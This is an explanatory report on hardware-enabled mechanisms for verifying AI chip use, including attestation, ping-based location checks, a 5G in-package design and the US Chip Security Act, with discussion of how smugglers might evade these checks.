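# Hardware-enabled mechanisms for AI verification and the grant programmes that fund them

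## What hardware-enabled mechanisms are and what they rest on

A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a feature of an AI chip, its firmware or the equipment around it that helps an outsider verify or enforce rules about the chip's use. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor, such as Nvidia's H100, built to train and run large AI models. Firmware is the low-level software that starts the chip and runs its basic functions. The rules might concern where the chip is, how many other chips it connects to, or how much computation it performs for one model. The outsider could be a government, a chip maker or the other party to a treaty. Many designs are still proposals, but the security parts they would use are already in commercial products.

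*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines these mechanisms broadly. Its definition covers network cards and switches as well as accelerators, and includes firmware or driver updates that use security features already in the chip. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), has a more narrowly worded definition, "secure components embedded in AI chips or related hardware". The difference matters because a change to a chip's design can take several years to reach production, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, and makers keep shipping chips without it in the meantime. An update can reach at least some of the chips that data centres already own.

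The grant announcement *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* gives two consumer examples of the technique, the iPhone's block on apps from outside Apple's App Store and Nvidia's limits on cryptocurrency mining. Standard hardware security features enforce both. In each case, the manufacturer restricts what people can do with a device they own and physically possess. A data-centre operator likewise owns and physically possesses its AI chips.

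Neither product fits the definition perfectly. O'Gara and colleagues reserve the term for features that serve AI policy goals. Apple's block serves none, though CNAS calls it an HEM. Nvidia's limit comes closer, since it restricts what an owner can compute on a powerful processor. Both seem best treated as precedents for the method. They are weak evidence of how well the method would resist attack, because a phone owner who wants a forbidden app will spend far less on breaking the lock than a company or state that wants a frontier model.

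### Where the idea came from

In October 2023 the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls on AI chips and, in the same rule, asked for proposals for "hardware-based technical solutions" that could limit the training of large models. Chips with such features might be exempt from the controls. In January 2024 CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, introduced the phrase "on-chip governance mechanisms" and sketched a security module that would stop a chip from operating unless its firmware and any required operating licence were up to date. Ten days later Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND published a working paper on "hardware-enabled governance mechanisms", which proposed licences that the chip itself checks and "fixed sets" of chips with fast links only to one another.

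The paper by O'Gara and colleagues came out of a workshop that the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, held in August 2024 for researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. The field was small, and Kulp was a lead author of both the RAND paper and the workshop paper. O'Gara also worked for Longview Philanthropy, one of the field's funders.

These early documents are now partly out of date. They cite Executive Order 14110, which required US developers to report very large training runs, as a rule that HEMs could help enforce, but the White House revoked the order in January 2025 (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Later designs still start from the engineering in these documents.

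### Why oversight starts with chips

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Anyone who has a dataset or an algorithm can copy it and send it abroad in seconds, but the chips that provide compute are physical objects, and each can be in only one place at a time.

Ansari lists three properties of compute that follow from this. It is detectable, because large training runs need buildings full of equipment and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a government can refuse someone access to advanced chips. And it is quantifiable, because floating-point operations (FLOP), the unit engineers use to count AI computation, give a rough measure of how much compute went into a model.

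Very few firms make cutting-edge chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes how the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines these chips require, and how Taiwan's TSMC dominates their fabrication. Nvidia leads in design. A handful of allied countries could therefore, in principle, get a mechanism built into every new leading chip. The burden on everyone else would be light, because so few chips would be affected. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000.

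The Harack report proposes using hardware and cryptography for continuous verification because satellite images and inspectors cannot provide it. Satellite images show the rough size of a data centre but not its computations. Inspectors can count machines and trace cables, but the world already has millions of AI chips, and nobody could inspect them all thoroughly and often. The report therefore reserves inspectors for initial checks, repairs and random samples.

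The concentration of supply may not last. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have all started chip design projects, which weakens Nvidia's dominance in design, though probably not TSMC's in fabrication. Ansari compares the shrinking time available with estimates by Aarne, Fist and Withers that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the feature, and that it would take about four more years before enough chips in use carried it. Had the work begun in earnest in January 2024, wide coverage would have come between mid-2029 and early 2032.

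### The parts the proposals share

Nearly every proposal needs a secret key inside the chip. The chip signs messages with this private key, and anyone with the mathematically linked public key can check the signatures but cannot forge them. In the strongest arrangement, a small security module generates both keys on the chip and never releases the private one, while a registry holds the public one. O'Gara and colleagues consider it less secure to create the private key elsewhere, copy it onto the chip and delete the original. Nvidia's H100 already has a private key in hardware.

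Secure boot is a start-up check that lets a device run only firmware signed by an approved party. Secure boot alone still accepts old firmware with known vulnerabilities, because the signature remains valid. Rollback protection prevents this by having the chip store the number of the newest version it has accepted and reject any version with a lower number.

That stored number has to be kept in a monotonic counter, whose value can rise but never fall, even when the power goes off. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow to write and wears out, so it cannot record every operation a fast chip performs. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count at intervals, perhaps hourly, with a capacitor that holds enough energy to save the last value if the power fails. For rare events, such as activating a licence, the chip could irreversibly burn a fuse each time.

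Keys, counters and licences all need secure memory, which keeps its contents through a power cut and which only one designated component can read or write. Designs that measure usage also need secure meters. Today's AI chips already count operations and data transfers for debugging, but the user can reset the counts. Licences with an expiry date need a secure clock, or an owner could stockpile them and use them all at once. The owner may try to slow that clock by changing the temperature or interfering with the power supply.

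The most elaborate shared part is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor. The machine's operator cannot read the code and data inside it, or alter them without being detected. Cloud companies use TEEs to run customers' software without seeing the customers' data. A TEE could also run a regulator's tests on a developer's model without revealing the model to the regulator or the tests to the developer. O'Gara and colleagues are not sure that every scheme needs one, since a security module with good meters might be enough and would slow the chip less. Nvidia did not intend the TEE in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, and commercial products are generally built to resist less determined attackers than a treaty or an export rule would have to account for.

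### What a signed reply proves

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity or state. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a registered chip is running approved firmware. The regulator's server picks a random number, *n*, that it has never used before, and sends it to the chip. The chip computes *h*, a short digital fingerprint of its firmware, signs *n* and *h* together with its private key, and returns the result. The server checks the signature with the chip's registered public key, confirms that *n* is the number it just sent, and compares *h* with the fingerprint of the approved version.

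If everything matches, a device that holds the private key produced the reply after the server sent *n*. The server must send a new *n* each time, because otherwise the owner could record one good reply and replay it for years, whatever the chip was doing.

The signature does not prove that the key is still only in the original chip. An owner who extracts the key can load it into a second device, which will then pass the same test, while the original could be anywhere. The reply also does not show where the chip is (for that the server must also time the answer), what it computed earlier, or whether the owner has other, unregistered chips. And *h* is only as reliable as the circuit that measured it, because even a perfectly secure module will sign a false measurement.

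Harack and colleagues suggest repeating such challenges every few seconds, which would leave an owner little time to open the hardware between replies. They add that AI chips often break down, so a chip that stops replying has not necessarily been attacked.

### Functions and purposes

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms by function into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Monitoring detects how people use compute, for instance from billing records or power consumption. Verification proves that a claim of compliance is true. Enforcement constrains or penalises use that breaks the rules, as when a chip slows down after its licence runs out.

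The same hardware can often do more than one of these jobs. A regulator could collect signed counts of a chip's operations to monitor a data centre. A developer could offer those counts as proof that a training run stayed below a legal threshold. If the chip were licensed for a fixed number of operations and stopped when it reached that number, the count would also enforce a limit. These uses require similar engineering, but enforcement gives someone other than the owner control over the machine.

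The most immediate purpose of hardware-enabled mechanisms is export control. According to CNAS, US exporters and officials have no reliable way of knowing who holds a chip once it has left the country. Its working paper describes a smuggler who bought 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company and placed them in a Malaysian data centre, so that inspectors would find them where they were supposed to be. The chips then went on to China.

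HEMs could also protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Encrypted links between chips and stronger TEEs would make the weights harder to steal, and the same technology could support verification. Protecting weights is the politically easiest use of HEMs, because the chips' owner wants the protection to work.

The most ambitious use of these mechanisms is to verify international agreements. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort. The main difficulty is that a state has to reveal enough to show that it is complying without exposing its military or commercial secrets. Harack and colleagues point to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, for which engineers began developing verification equipment years before it was signed.

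### Whom the mechanisms must withstand

How strong a mechanism must be depends on who might attack it. Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguish three settings, which O'Gara and colleagues also adopt. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to being caught. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid being caught. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very heavily and do not care whether they are caught.

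Many proponents design for the covert adversary, because the mechanism then only has to make cheating likely to be detected. CNAS suggests that chips on which tampering leaves a lasting mark could be secure enough wherever occasional physical inspections are possible. Ansari likewise argues for the kind of assurance that the International Atomic Energy Agency provides for nuclear material, rather than absolute tamper-proofing.

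Inspectors can detect tampering without examining every chip. Suppose an operator has altered 1% of the chips in a large data centre and every alteration leaves a visible mark. An inspector who examines 300 chips at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). That risk may well deter a government that would lose a treaty or a company that would lose its supply of chips.

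The argument fails if a single altered device is enough to defeat the whole system, a case that Harack and colleagues raise, because a random sample will almost certainly miss that device. It also fails once the holder no longer risks anything by being caught. The Malaysian shell company was a covert adversary for as long as it needed to fool inspectors. Whoever received the 2,400 chips in China had no inspection to fear, and the only protection against such a holder would be the chip's own defences.

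## Timing a chip's replies to find where it is

A signed reply to a challenge identifies the key that signed it. The verifier can also time the reply to learn roughly where that key is. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that comes back quickly cannot have come from far away. Researchers call this technique delay-based or ping-based location verification. A ping is a short message that one computer sends another to measure the round-trip time.

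In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Brass and Aarne (2024) argued for using this timing method against chip smuggling. They thought a software-only version would be cheap and could run on existing chips. An unsigned implementation plan with the same title later filled in many of the steps.

### From delay to distance

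The check needs a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. The landmark starts a clock when it sends the chip a random number to sign, and stops it when the signed reply arrives. The landmark does all the timing, so the chip does not need an accurate clock.

Most AI chips cannot run an internet connection, so the CPU in the same server has to relay the messages. This is harmless as long as the CPU can only pass on the chip's signatures. If the CPU had a copy of the chip's key, it could sign replies itself. The landmark would then be measuring the distance to the CPU, and the AI chip could be anywhere.

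If *t* is the round-trip time and *v* the speed of the signal, the distance *d* between chip and landmark obeys

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

The division by two is there because the signal has to go out and come back. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, which gives these upper limits:

| Round trip | Limit with light in fibre | Limit with light in a vacuum |
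|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |

The vacuum limit always holds because no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum. The fibre limit is tighter, but it assumes that the owner has no faster link, such as a laser or radio connection. The time the chip spends signing also counts as travel time, so each millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the fibre limit, which keeps the limit correct but makes it less useful.

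A short delay therefore proves that the chip is near, but a long delay doesn't prove that it is far away. Internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. Brass and Aarne give average round trips from Seoul of about 356 ms to Shanghai and 349 ms to Bratislava, although Bratislava is roughly nine times further away. An owner can also delay a reply on purpose.

One worked example uses real internet timings and a landmark in Osaka. A Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and a signal between the chip and the landmark takes 4.665 ms each way. Given the speed of signals in fibre, the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. If the company instead resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 ms each way and the limit grows to 4,848 km. The chip could then be in Japan or China, which gives an investigator a reason to ask about it.

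Renting a better line would not let the Shanghai buyer pass the chip off as the one in Tokyo, because Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka and even a perfectly straight fibre would need 6.8 ms each way. But if regulators used the vacuum limit of 300 km per millisecond, the Tokyo reply would give a radius of 1,400 km. That just includes Shanghai, so the reply could not rule out Shanghai and the honest owner's chip would fail the check. A landmark in Tokyo would fix this particular case. Brass and Aarne expected failures of this kind in perhaps more than half of cases if regulators used the vacuum speed. A LessWrong post, *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, also identified frequent false alarms as a problem after a few feasibility exercises.

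### Combining several landmarks

The chip must lie within a circle around each landmark, so it must be where all the circles overlap. With landmarks on several sides, this overlap can be much smaller than any single circle.

The unsigned plan uses calibration to shrink the circles further. The landmarks first ping one another over known distances to measure how delay relates to distance on the local networks. Each landmark then pings the chip about 20 times and keeps the fastest result, because congestion only adds time. The plan also recommends repeating the whole process over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the readings stay suspicious.

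The smaller region is a statistical estimate, not a physical limit, because the proposed calibration curve covers about 95% of the landmarks' own measurements. An owner with an unusually direct line can make the curve underestimate the chip's distance, but the limit set by the speed of light still holds.

Published tests suggest an accuracy of about 100 km. According to the plan, Kohls and Diaz achieved this in Europe with 80 landmarks, and Sheng and colleagues achieved similar precision in the United States with 450. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) of about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Any of these accuracies would be enough to tell Tokyo from Shanghai, but they leave much less margin for telling Gdansk in Poland from Kaliningrad in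 Russia, about 100 km away.

### Why not GPS or an internet address?

GPS can be accurate to about 3 metres, far better than any timing scheme. But the chip would have to work out its own position from unencrypted satellite signals and then report it, and anyone who controls the building can feed it false signals. Brass and Aarne cite a demonstration of this that cost about $200. The real signals also cannot get through the walls of many data centres, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* The unsigned plan still includes authenticated satellite signals, such as those from Europe's Galileo system, for sites close to a border, where the owner would need to install antennas.

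Internet addresses are even easier to fake. Commercial databases match each address to a place, but Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot (2015) note that a proxy server evades them by forwarding traffic under its own address. Proxies are much less effective against a timing check because they usually lengthen the path, which widens the circle where the chip could be and makes the chip look more suspicious.

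A bill before the US Congress would require location checks on exported AI chips, so CSET researchers compared ways of doing them. They judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only ping-based checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. GPS, network-based location, video inspections, inventory software and asking owners to mail chips in all fell short on security.

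### The H100 prototype and Nvidia's software

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) report in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a "rudimentary version" has worked on Nvidia's H100, but they give no figure for its accuracy. This shows that the method does not require new chips, though it is not evidence of how well the check would withstand an owner trying to defeat it. Any version on that chip requires trust in the private key in the H100's hardware, the landmarks' positions and clocks, and the software that keeps the server's CPU from misusing the key.

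Nvidia has since developed its own version, which estimates a chip's location from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs. Avellar and Grunewald expected it to appear first on Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software combines these delays with telemetry, the status data that servers send about themselves. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

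The software began as an opt-in service. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that emerging cloud providers outside the United States must deploy it, but gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News. As of early December, there was no public record of how the requirement works in practice.

Such software runs on the operator's own machines, and *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) points out that the operator can switch it off or delete it. Requiring providers to run the software helps, because a provider then has to explain why its chips have stopped replying. The requirement does little about buyers who have no dealings with Nvidia. Many chips reach their users through server makers, distributors and small resellers, and a smuggler at the end of that chain has no reason to install the software.

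### What it would cost

Brass and Aarne estimate that the whole scheme would cost less than $1 million, including several years of maintenance. They think several dozen landmark servers at most would be enough to show that chips are outside restricted countries. In calculations they call "extremely tentative", each server costs $1,500–3,000 to set up and $2,000–6,500 a year to run. At those rates, 40 servers would cost $300,000–900,000 over three years.

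Avellar and Grunewald put the cost much higher, at under $1 million for the firmware alone plus $2.5–12.5 million a year for the landmark network. They attribute this estimate to Brass and Aarne, whose 2024 paper contains no such annual cost. The two estimates cannot both describe the same network, because at Brass and Aarne's prices even $2.5 million a year would keep about 385 to 1,250 servers running.

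A network of that size is plausible. The American test used 450 landmarks, and a regulator who wanted the same precision in many countries would need far more than several dozen. The cheaper network can only show whether a chip is outside a restricted country. Either network would cost little compared with Nvidia's profits, so the disagreement affects the size of the budget more than the case for building a network.

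CSET also compared the cost of pinging with that of sending inspectors. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pinging, Feldgoise told Tavenner. The result depends on what the researchers assumed about smugglers and how well each method detects them. CSET still recommends adding a small number of inspections.

Pings and inspections catch different tricks. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas, with serial-number stickers, of servers that had already gone to China. A replica has no key, so it could not have answered a ping. Inspectors can go and look at the chips that do not answer.

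### Ways round the check

The most damaging attack is to copy the chip's key. If an attacker puts the copy in a device near a landmark, timing cannot reveal the deception, because the landmark correctly measures the distance to that device instead of to the chip.

Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by measurable hardware quirks instead of a stored key. In small-scale tests, they re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy. That is encouraging, but a verifier would have to distinguish one chip from a very large number of others, even when an owner is trying to imitate it.

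Attackers could also make the landmarks report false times. Brass and Aarne cite work by Jiang and colleagues in which controlling a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 km. The unsigned plan would combine the measurements in a way that tolerates false reports from some landmarks, and would run the timing software in trusted execution environments. Landmarks inside China would make the estimates more precise, but the Chinese military could get physical access to them.

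An owner can also exploit the network between chip and landmark by delaying every reply, which enlarges the circles until they cover both the permitted place and the real one. In experiments by Gill and colleagues, also cited by Brass and Aarne, added delays could shift an estimate by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. A hard cut-off solves most of this problem by treating the chip's location as unverified if the reply takes longer than a set number of milliseconds, whatever the reason for the delay.

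Speeding replies up is harder to stop. An owner can lease "dark fibre", unused cable that avoids other traffic and the internet's detours. Brass and Aarne estimate that a line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which is affordable for anyone running a large cluster. The extra 100 km adds only 1 ms to the round trip, which ordinary network variation can easily hide.

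The proposed remedy is to create a central registry that ties each chip to a declared site and to add more landmarks in risky regions. A smuggler would then need chips registered close to where they will run. This makes the fraud harder, but a buyer could still commit it through a shell company in a city such as Gdansk.

A chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot reply to a ping. Avellar and Grunewald stress that pinging therefore gives little visibility between export and installation, which is when a smuggler would divert a shipment. The unsigned plan would require owners to report when they resell or retire a chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that officials pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office, which is too little time to fetch them discreetly from another country. This works even for a chip that nobody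 has switched on, though the embassy would need secure storage and staff who can spot a fake.

No location check touches a Chinese company that rents permitted chips over the internet, or one that uses chips made in China.

### A radio inside the chip package

In the schemes described so far, a chip that fails the check keeps computing unless someone links the result to a licence. In November 2026, Rajaraman and colleagues, engineers at Texas A&M University, published a design for a chip that stops computing when it fails.

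The design would put a 5G radio, a cryptographic engine and an "interlock", a circuit that can halt computation, in the same package as the GPU. The landmark is a 5G base station at the approved site, run by a licensed carrier and not by the chip's owner. Replies do not pass through the host computer, so there is no monitoring software for the owner to delete. The verifier also checks the base station the chip reports against the carrier's records, which should expose a fake base station.

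The main technical gain is steadier timing. A verifier has to accept the slowest honest replies, and an attacker can use the slack. Suppose a smuggled chip sends its traffic through a long fibre to an approved base station. If *T* is the longest round trip the verifier accepts and *T*ₘᵢₙ the fastest honest one, the longest relay that can hide is

*d* = *v* × (*T* − *T*ₘᵢₙ) / 2

In simulations of the low-latency 5G service that Rajaraman and colleagues use, *T* was 5.72 ms and *T*ₘᵢₙ was 3.11 ms, which leaves time for a relay over about 260 km of fibre. On ordinary 5G the figures were 56.40 and 17.11 ms, which leaves time for a relay over almost 4,000 km. Devices on the simulated ordinary network can transmit only every 10 ms, so a slightly delayed reply often goes out at the same time as one that was not delayed. The low-latency service shortens that interval to 1.25 ms. With it, the verifier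 rejected 27% of replies relayed over 150 km, 99% at 250 km and all of them from 300 km.

The other change stems from the same group's involvement in an earlier design, PowerCATS, which timed signals over the power line and erased the chip's key after a failed check. If the verifier sets its time limit so that one honest reply in 1,000 is too slow, an honest chip has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 checks (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). When Rajaraman and colleagues applied a permanent lock to their simulated timings, it disabled 11 of 20 honest chips.

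5G CATS instead uses short leases, which are signed permissions to compute for a limited time. The chip gets a lease each time it passes a check. If it misses a check, it halts when the lease runs out and starts again after it next passes one. Cutting off the radio also halts it. In the replay, no honest chip lost more than one round.

Leases alone would let a chip on a short relay keep working between failures, so the verifier also counts failures and flags any chip that fails nine or more of its last 1,000 checks. This caught all 20 chips relayed across 100 km and 14 of 20 relayed across 50 km, without flagging any chip that wasn't relayed. At 100 km, the Kaliningrad distance, flagging a chip took a median of 374 checks. The designers let whoever runs the system decide what should happen to a flagged chip.

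Rajaraman and colleagues also calculate that a verifier could be up to 1,410 km from the chip and still detect an attacker 3,000 km away, compared with at most 619 km for PowerCATS. The comparison is rough because the PowerCATS figures come from a formula that assumes no queues.

These results come from a simulation of a single chip 300 metres from the base station, with no other traffic. Nobody has yet shown how the timing performs when thousands of chips share a cell, and the simulation did not include the check against the carrier's records. Each approved site would need its own private 5G cell, because public networks almost never offer the low-latency service. The design also needs a new chip package, so it would not work on H100s already in use. Rajaraman and colleagues assume that the package resists tampering, since a copied key would defeat the radio check too.

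## The Chip Security Act and the dispute over mandatory chip tracking

No US law yet requires AI chip owners to let their chips respond to pings from a landmark server, and Nvidia's own requirement has little effect on buyers who don't deal with the company. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make the Commerce Department require some form of anti-smuggling check on the advanced data-centre chips that American firms sell abroad. The check would not have to be a ping, although the first version of the bill came close to requiring one. As of 9 December 2026, the bill was part of the negotiated annual defence bill, and Congress had not yet held the final votes.

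### From a short bill to part of the defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 8 May 2025. A week later Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) with seven co-sponsors. Four of the eight House sponsors were Republicans and four were Democrats, including Bill Foster of Illinois.

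That August, Huizenga tried and failed to attach the Chip Security Act to the previous year's defence bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the act 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to the Office of Representative Bill Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS* press release. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that it would cost the federal government $12 million over 2026–2031, if Congress provides the money. The estimate excludes what chip makers and data centres would pay.

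The defence bill is an attractive place to attach other legislation because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). In July 2026 senators prepared to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to their version, according to a news report that the Office of Senator Jim Banks republished as *Tech* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would temporarily ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chip-making equipment. The sales ban would make tracking more important, since Chinese buyers who could not get a chip legally would pay smugglers more for it.

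Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the package needed on 3 December. Congressional leaders released the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) on 8 December. It contains all three measures, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary of reports by the South China Morning Post and Bloomberg. The House Rules Committee was due to consider the bill the next day, and Bloomberg expected Congress to pass it within days.

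### What Commerce could require

Huizenga set out the requirements in detail in an amendment he filed on 28 June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Negotiators had until December to alter it, so the details of the final bill may differ. The amendment defines a "chip security mechanism" as any security mechanism in software, firmware or hardware, or any physical one, and lists four kinds:

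- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be;
- periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another body that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for;
- ping-based location checks through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

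An attestation in this list is a statement by the company, not one that the chip signs with its own key. The company must also keep continuous and secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. An American cloud company that runs its own data centre in Malaysia could meet that condition, but a server maker that sells machines to a Malaysian customer could not.

The Secretary of Commerce chooses among the methods after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and may set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, Commerce could require pings from a little-known reseller in a smuggling hub but accept a written statement from a large American cloud company. It could also comply with the law without requiring pings from anyone.

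The amendment covers products in the export-control categories that include advanced AI chips and computers built around them, plus close equivalents, but only if the products are designed or marketed for data centres. This exempts gaming cards, even if someone builds a cluster out of them. Central processors, network switch chips and all chips inside the United States are also exempt. A manufacturer such as TSMC has no obligations for chips it makes but does not design.

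The requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip already in a foreign data centre when the rule takes effect would not be covered until someone re-exports or transfers it. Millions of AI chips are already in use, so the law would take years to cover most of them unless Commerce finds another way to include them.

The Secretary has 210 days after the bill becomes law to report to Congress on which mechanisms to propose, 270 days to publish draft regulations and one year to issue the final rule. If the president signs the bill in December 2026, these deadlines fall in July, September and December 2027. The rule must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. It applies only as far as it matches the recommendations in Commerce's report, so a cautious report would produce a weak rule.

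Commerce may also keep a register of each chip's location and user, and require firms in the supply chain to provide the information. Location checks need such a register to tie a chip to a declared site. Breaking the rules would count as an export-control violation.

### How the bill changed

The original U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) text of May 2025 was much shorter and stricter than the amendment of June 2026:

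| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Show reliably whether someone has diverted the chip to a destination of concern |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| What follows from that study | Commerce must require the mechanisms it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
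| Reports of diversion or tampering | Licensed exporters must report credible information | The final rule may include a duty to report |
| Waiver | None | Possible, with 30 days' notice to Congress |

"Destinations of concern" are countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and any others that Commerce adds.

Most of the loosening of the bill's requirements came early. The 15 July 2025 draft of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) listed audits and company statements alongside pings and doubled the first deadline to a year. Huizenga's August amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) still called for a mechanism that "permits location verification", but by March 2026 the committee's text called only for a way to verify diversion.

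The June amendment slightly weakened the bill again after the unanimous vote. The committee's version had required protection "to the maximum extent practicable" and a final rule that "includes" a duty to report failed checks. The amendment replaced the first phrase with the link to Commerce's recommendations and changed "includes" to "may include".

The original bill would also have made Commerce study ways to change how smuggled chips function and "workload verification", which means checking what a chip computes. The June amendment drops both studies, though a catch-all clause would let the Secretary look into either topic. Under another clause, nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would make a chip stop working outside an approved area. Nor does the bill direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, such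 as the 5G radio that Rajaraman and colleagues designed.

These clauses prevent anyone from reading the bill as an instruction to build a kill switch, but they do not ban kill switches or change Commerce's other export-control powers. In practice, though, Commerce would have little reason to push chip makers beyond software, firmware and inspections in the first few years.

### What inspections and paperwork can miss

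In March 2026, a week before the committee's vote, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The indictment gave the bill new urgency. Inspectors in the case allegedly saw only replica servers with serial-number stickers on them.

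If the allegations are true, they expose a problem with the first method on the bill's list. An inspector who only counts machines and reads labels cannot detect a convincing replica. Inspecting more machines would not help, because the usual argument for random sampling assumes that the inspector will recognise a missing or altered chip on seeing it.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which should instead be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are. Surprise audits would help only a little, because they would stop an operator from borrowing real servers for the day but would not expose replicas that stay in the racks all year.

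A better inspection would test the hardware. The inspector could switch on a server, disconnect it from the outside world and have the chip sign a fresh random number. A replica would fail because it has no key. If the server stayed connected, a replica could pass the number to the real chip in China and return that chip's signature. The June amendment does not prevent Commerce from requiring such a test or oblige it to do so.

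Officials could also use the return requests that Avellar and Grunewald propose. These would give specialists time to examine the hardware properly, but honest data centre operators would have to pull working equipment out of their racks. Commerce could approve this method under the bill's catch-all category.

Documents are the cheapest check and the easiest to pass. Invoices, shipping records and end-user statements record what the parties declared, and the Malaysian shell company that bought 2,400 chips could declare a plausible buyer and address. Paperwork is more useful after another check has failed, because investigators can use it to find out who last held the chip. The company attestations in the bill are stronger than ordinary paperwork only if Commerce verifies that the company controls the chips.

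Pings cover several of these gaps but not all, and CSET recommends combining pings with a few inspections. The bill allows this, and the Super Micro allegations are a good argument for Commerce to require it where the risk of smuggling is high.

### Whether the industry can do it

The sponsors justify the bill mainly as a response to chip smuggling. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that exporters need confidence that AI chips will not end up with the Chinese military. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) endorsed the bill as a way to make existing export controls more effective. The bill would also require the Commerce Department to consider whether chips with security mechanisms could go to more countries under looser controls, which the sponsors offer as a benefit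 to industry.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia may have taken a different position in private. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia representatives had responded to the measures in technical discussions by saying "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

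Foster's account is second-hand evidence from a co-sponsor. He said that Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the story. But his account is consistent with Nvidia's public announcement later that month that emerging foreign cloud providers must use its location software. That requirement makes it difficult for Nvidia to argue that the technique is infeasible.

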